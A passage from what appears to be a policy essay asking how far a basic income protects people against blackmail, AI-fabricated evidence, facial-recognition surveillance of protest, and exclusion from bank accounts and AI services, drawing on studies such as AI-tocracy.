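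A basic income reduces only the part of the threat that comes from lost income. Suppose the worker would lose their job if exposed, taking their income from 2,000 a month to 600, and would also feel shame as bad as losing half their income. The limit is then about 1.9, of which 1.20 comes from the lost income and 0.69 from the shame. A basic income of 900 a month reduces the limit to about 1.35. If exposure wouldn't affect their job, the limit is 0.69 with or without the basic income.

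A basic income makes a victim a better target for a blackmailer who wants cash. Someone willing to give up half their income to avoid the shame would pay up to 1,000 a month on an income of 2,000, and up to 1,450 if a basic income raised that to 2,900. Part of the money that protects them from an employer could therefore go to a blackmailer.

Paying may not end the threat, because the victim can't check that the blackmailer has deleted every copy. Victims who expect another demand have less reason to give in to this one. The blackmailer also loses leverage over a victim once the secret is published. A blackmailer with one victim may therefore hesitate to publish, but one who uses software to threaten thousands could expose a few to frighten the rest.

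AI can also fabricate the evidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) mentions a fake video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, surrendering. A president can deny such a video on television, but a teacher whose school receives fake photographs may lose the job before anyone shows they are fake. A secure income would at least pay the rent in the meantime.

### Surveillance and force

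Governments can threaten people with prison or violence, and an income does little to make either bearable. Such threats work best when people expect the government to identify them. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether facial recognition has helped the Chinese authorities prevent protests. They used news records of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and almost 3 million government purchasing contracts, according to MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*. Local police tended to buy more facial-recognition software in the quarter after unrest in their area.

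Police bought this software where there had been trouble, so simply comparing protests in places with more and less of it would be misleading. The study instead used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest on a given day. When conditions favoured unrest, unrest rose less in places whose police already had a lot of the software. An increase of one standard deviation in the software reduced the weather's effect by a quarter, and a similar increase in the software and high-resolution cameras together reduced it by half. AI bought by other government departments made no clear difference, so the explanation is probably not that these places had generally modern and competent local governments.

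This is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that the technology discouraged protest. The police still chose how much to buy, and in some versions of the analysis the main result narrowly misses statistical significance. News records may also leave out protests that censors hid, though the results were similar for different kinds of unrest. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. The data end in 2020, and China has kept expanding these systems. NED (2025), an American foundation that supports democracy abroad, describes "city brains" as well as facial-recognition cameras.

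Police forces that bought the software hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Needing fewer officers could matter as much as the drop in protests. A ruler who needs 10,000 officers to control a city has to recruit many people with friends and relatives in the crowd, and some may refuse to attack it. If software lets 1,000 officers do the job, the ruler can pick the most loyal and pay them well. Weapons that choose their targets without human approval, which Grey and Segerie list among the main dangers of AI, would leave nobody to refuse the order. The danger would be greater if automation had already removed the state's other reasons to keep its people content.

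When enforcement takes less work, more acts also become worth punishing. If each investigation occupies several officers for a week, a government may pursue only the organisers of a protest. If software can identify everyone who attended, the government can punish them all in small ways, such as a fine or a refused permit. This gives people a reason to stay away from protests, even if they would never have organised one.

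If the government also pays a basic income, surveillance makes the threat of stopping it more effective. Suppose someone without a job has 1,500 a month and would have 600 if the government stopped their basic income for protesting. If the police can identify one protester in ten, the person will accept demands of up to 0.09 to avoid losing the payment. If the police can identify nine in ten, the limit rises to 0.82. A payment that officials can't stop for one person, such as an equal dividend with strong legal protection, would remove this threat but not the threat of prison.

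### Access to accounts and AI

Money is useful only if someone will accept it. Nicolas Guillou, the judge under American sanctions, struggled to spend his salary. Ordinary people could face a milder version of his problem if a few firms provide the accounts they use to prove who they are. A person may need the same email address or phone number to log in to a bank, a work app and a benefits website. If the firm that provides it closes their account, they can be shut out of all three, and a basic income doesn't help someone who can't get into the bank account it is paid into.

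AI services could become another such bottleneck. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65 percent of American adults said in May 2026 that they had used a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, in the past week, up from 52 percent in early 2025. Among users, 39 percent said they were growing overly dependent on these systems for answers, and 22 percent said they had felt manipulated. These are users' own impressions, and they don't show that anyone would be stuck if a particular company refused to serve them.

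For now, most people could probably stop using an AI assistant or switch to another. The participants in Zhao and colleagues' experiment went without AI for two weeks and got help from other people. When Velez and colleagues recruited voters for their chatbot, they asked those who already used AI to bring a summary of their preferences from their old assistant. Participants' trust in the new chatbot rose slightly over the first month, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. Both studies attracted people who were willing to stop or switch, so others might find it harder.

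Someone who loses access to AI can still ask a colleague or hire an accountant, but that may become difficult if AI replaces such people and firms stop training accountants. A person without AI would also be at a disadvantage against an employer or official who still had it. Switching to another AI provider would not help if the leading companies shared a list of banned users, or if a government told all of them to refuse the same person.

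A secure income lets people pay for a second provider, but it can't make any provider accept them. The law could require the largest firms to serve everyone who follows published rules, as water companies must serve every household that pays. It could also require these firms to explain their decisions and keep an account open during an appeal. People would also be safer if they could run a capable AI model on their own computer and deal with government offices in person.

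### What money can still do

An income can help people resist these kinds of power indirectly, by giving them time, legal help and the means to move or speak out.

Anyone who challenges an account closure or a false accusation needs time to collect documents and attend hearings. De Liban's experience as a legal aid lawyer suggests that poor people often lack that time. The American trial shows that cash can free up some time, but not that recipients used that time to defend their rights.

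The argument for legal help rests more on reasoning than on experiments. Someone with savings can pay a lawyer, or at least buy food while a free lawyer works on the case. Canada's protesters and Uber's drivers waited years for a decision. Few people living on a basic income could also pay legal fees for that long, so public legal aid and faster courts might protect them better than a slightly larger payment.

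Money makes it easier to move away from a violent partner, a hostile landlord or a town where everyone has seen the fake photographs. The best evidence that this matters is on partner violence, where results from the Peruvian cash transfer described earlier suggest that being able to leave protected even women who stayed. But moving doesn't help against a company that operates everywhere, and a government can stop people at the border.

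Economic security may make people more willing to speak freely. The grants in Uganda and the water tanks in Brazil seem to have made some people readier to oppose the politicians in power, and a person who can live without their job has less reason to hide their opinions from their boss. But none of this shows that people would speak as freely if the government could search their messages and pick out their faces in a crowd.
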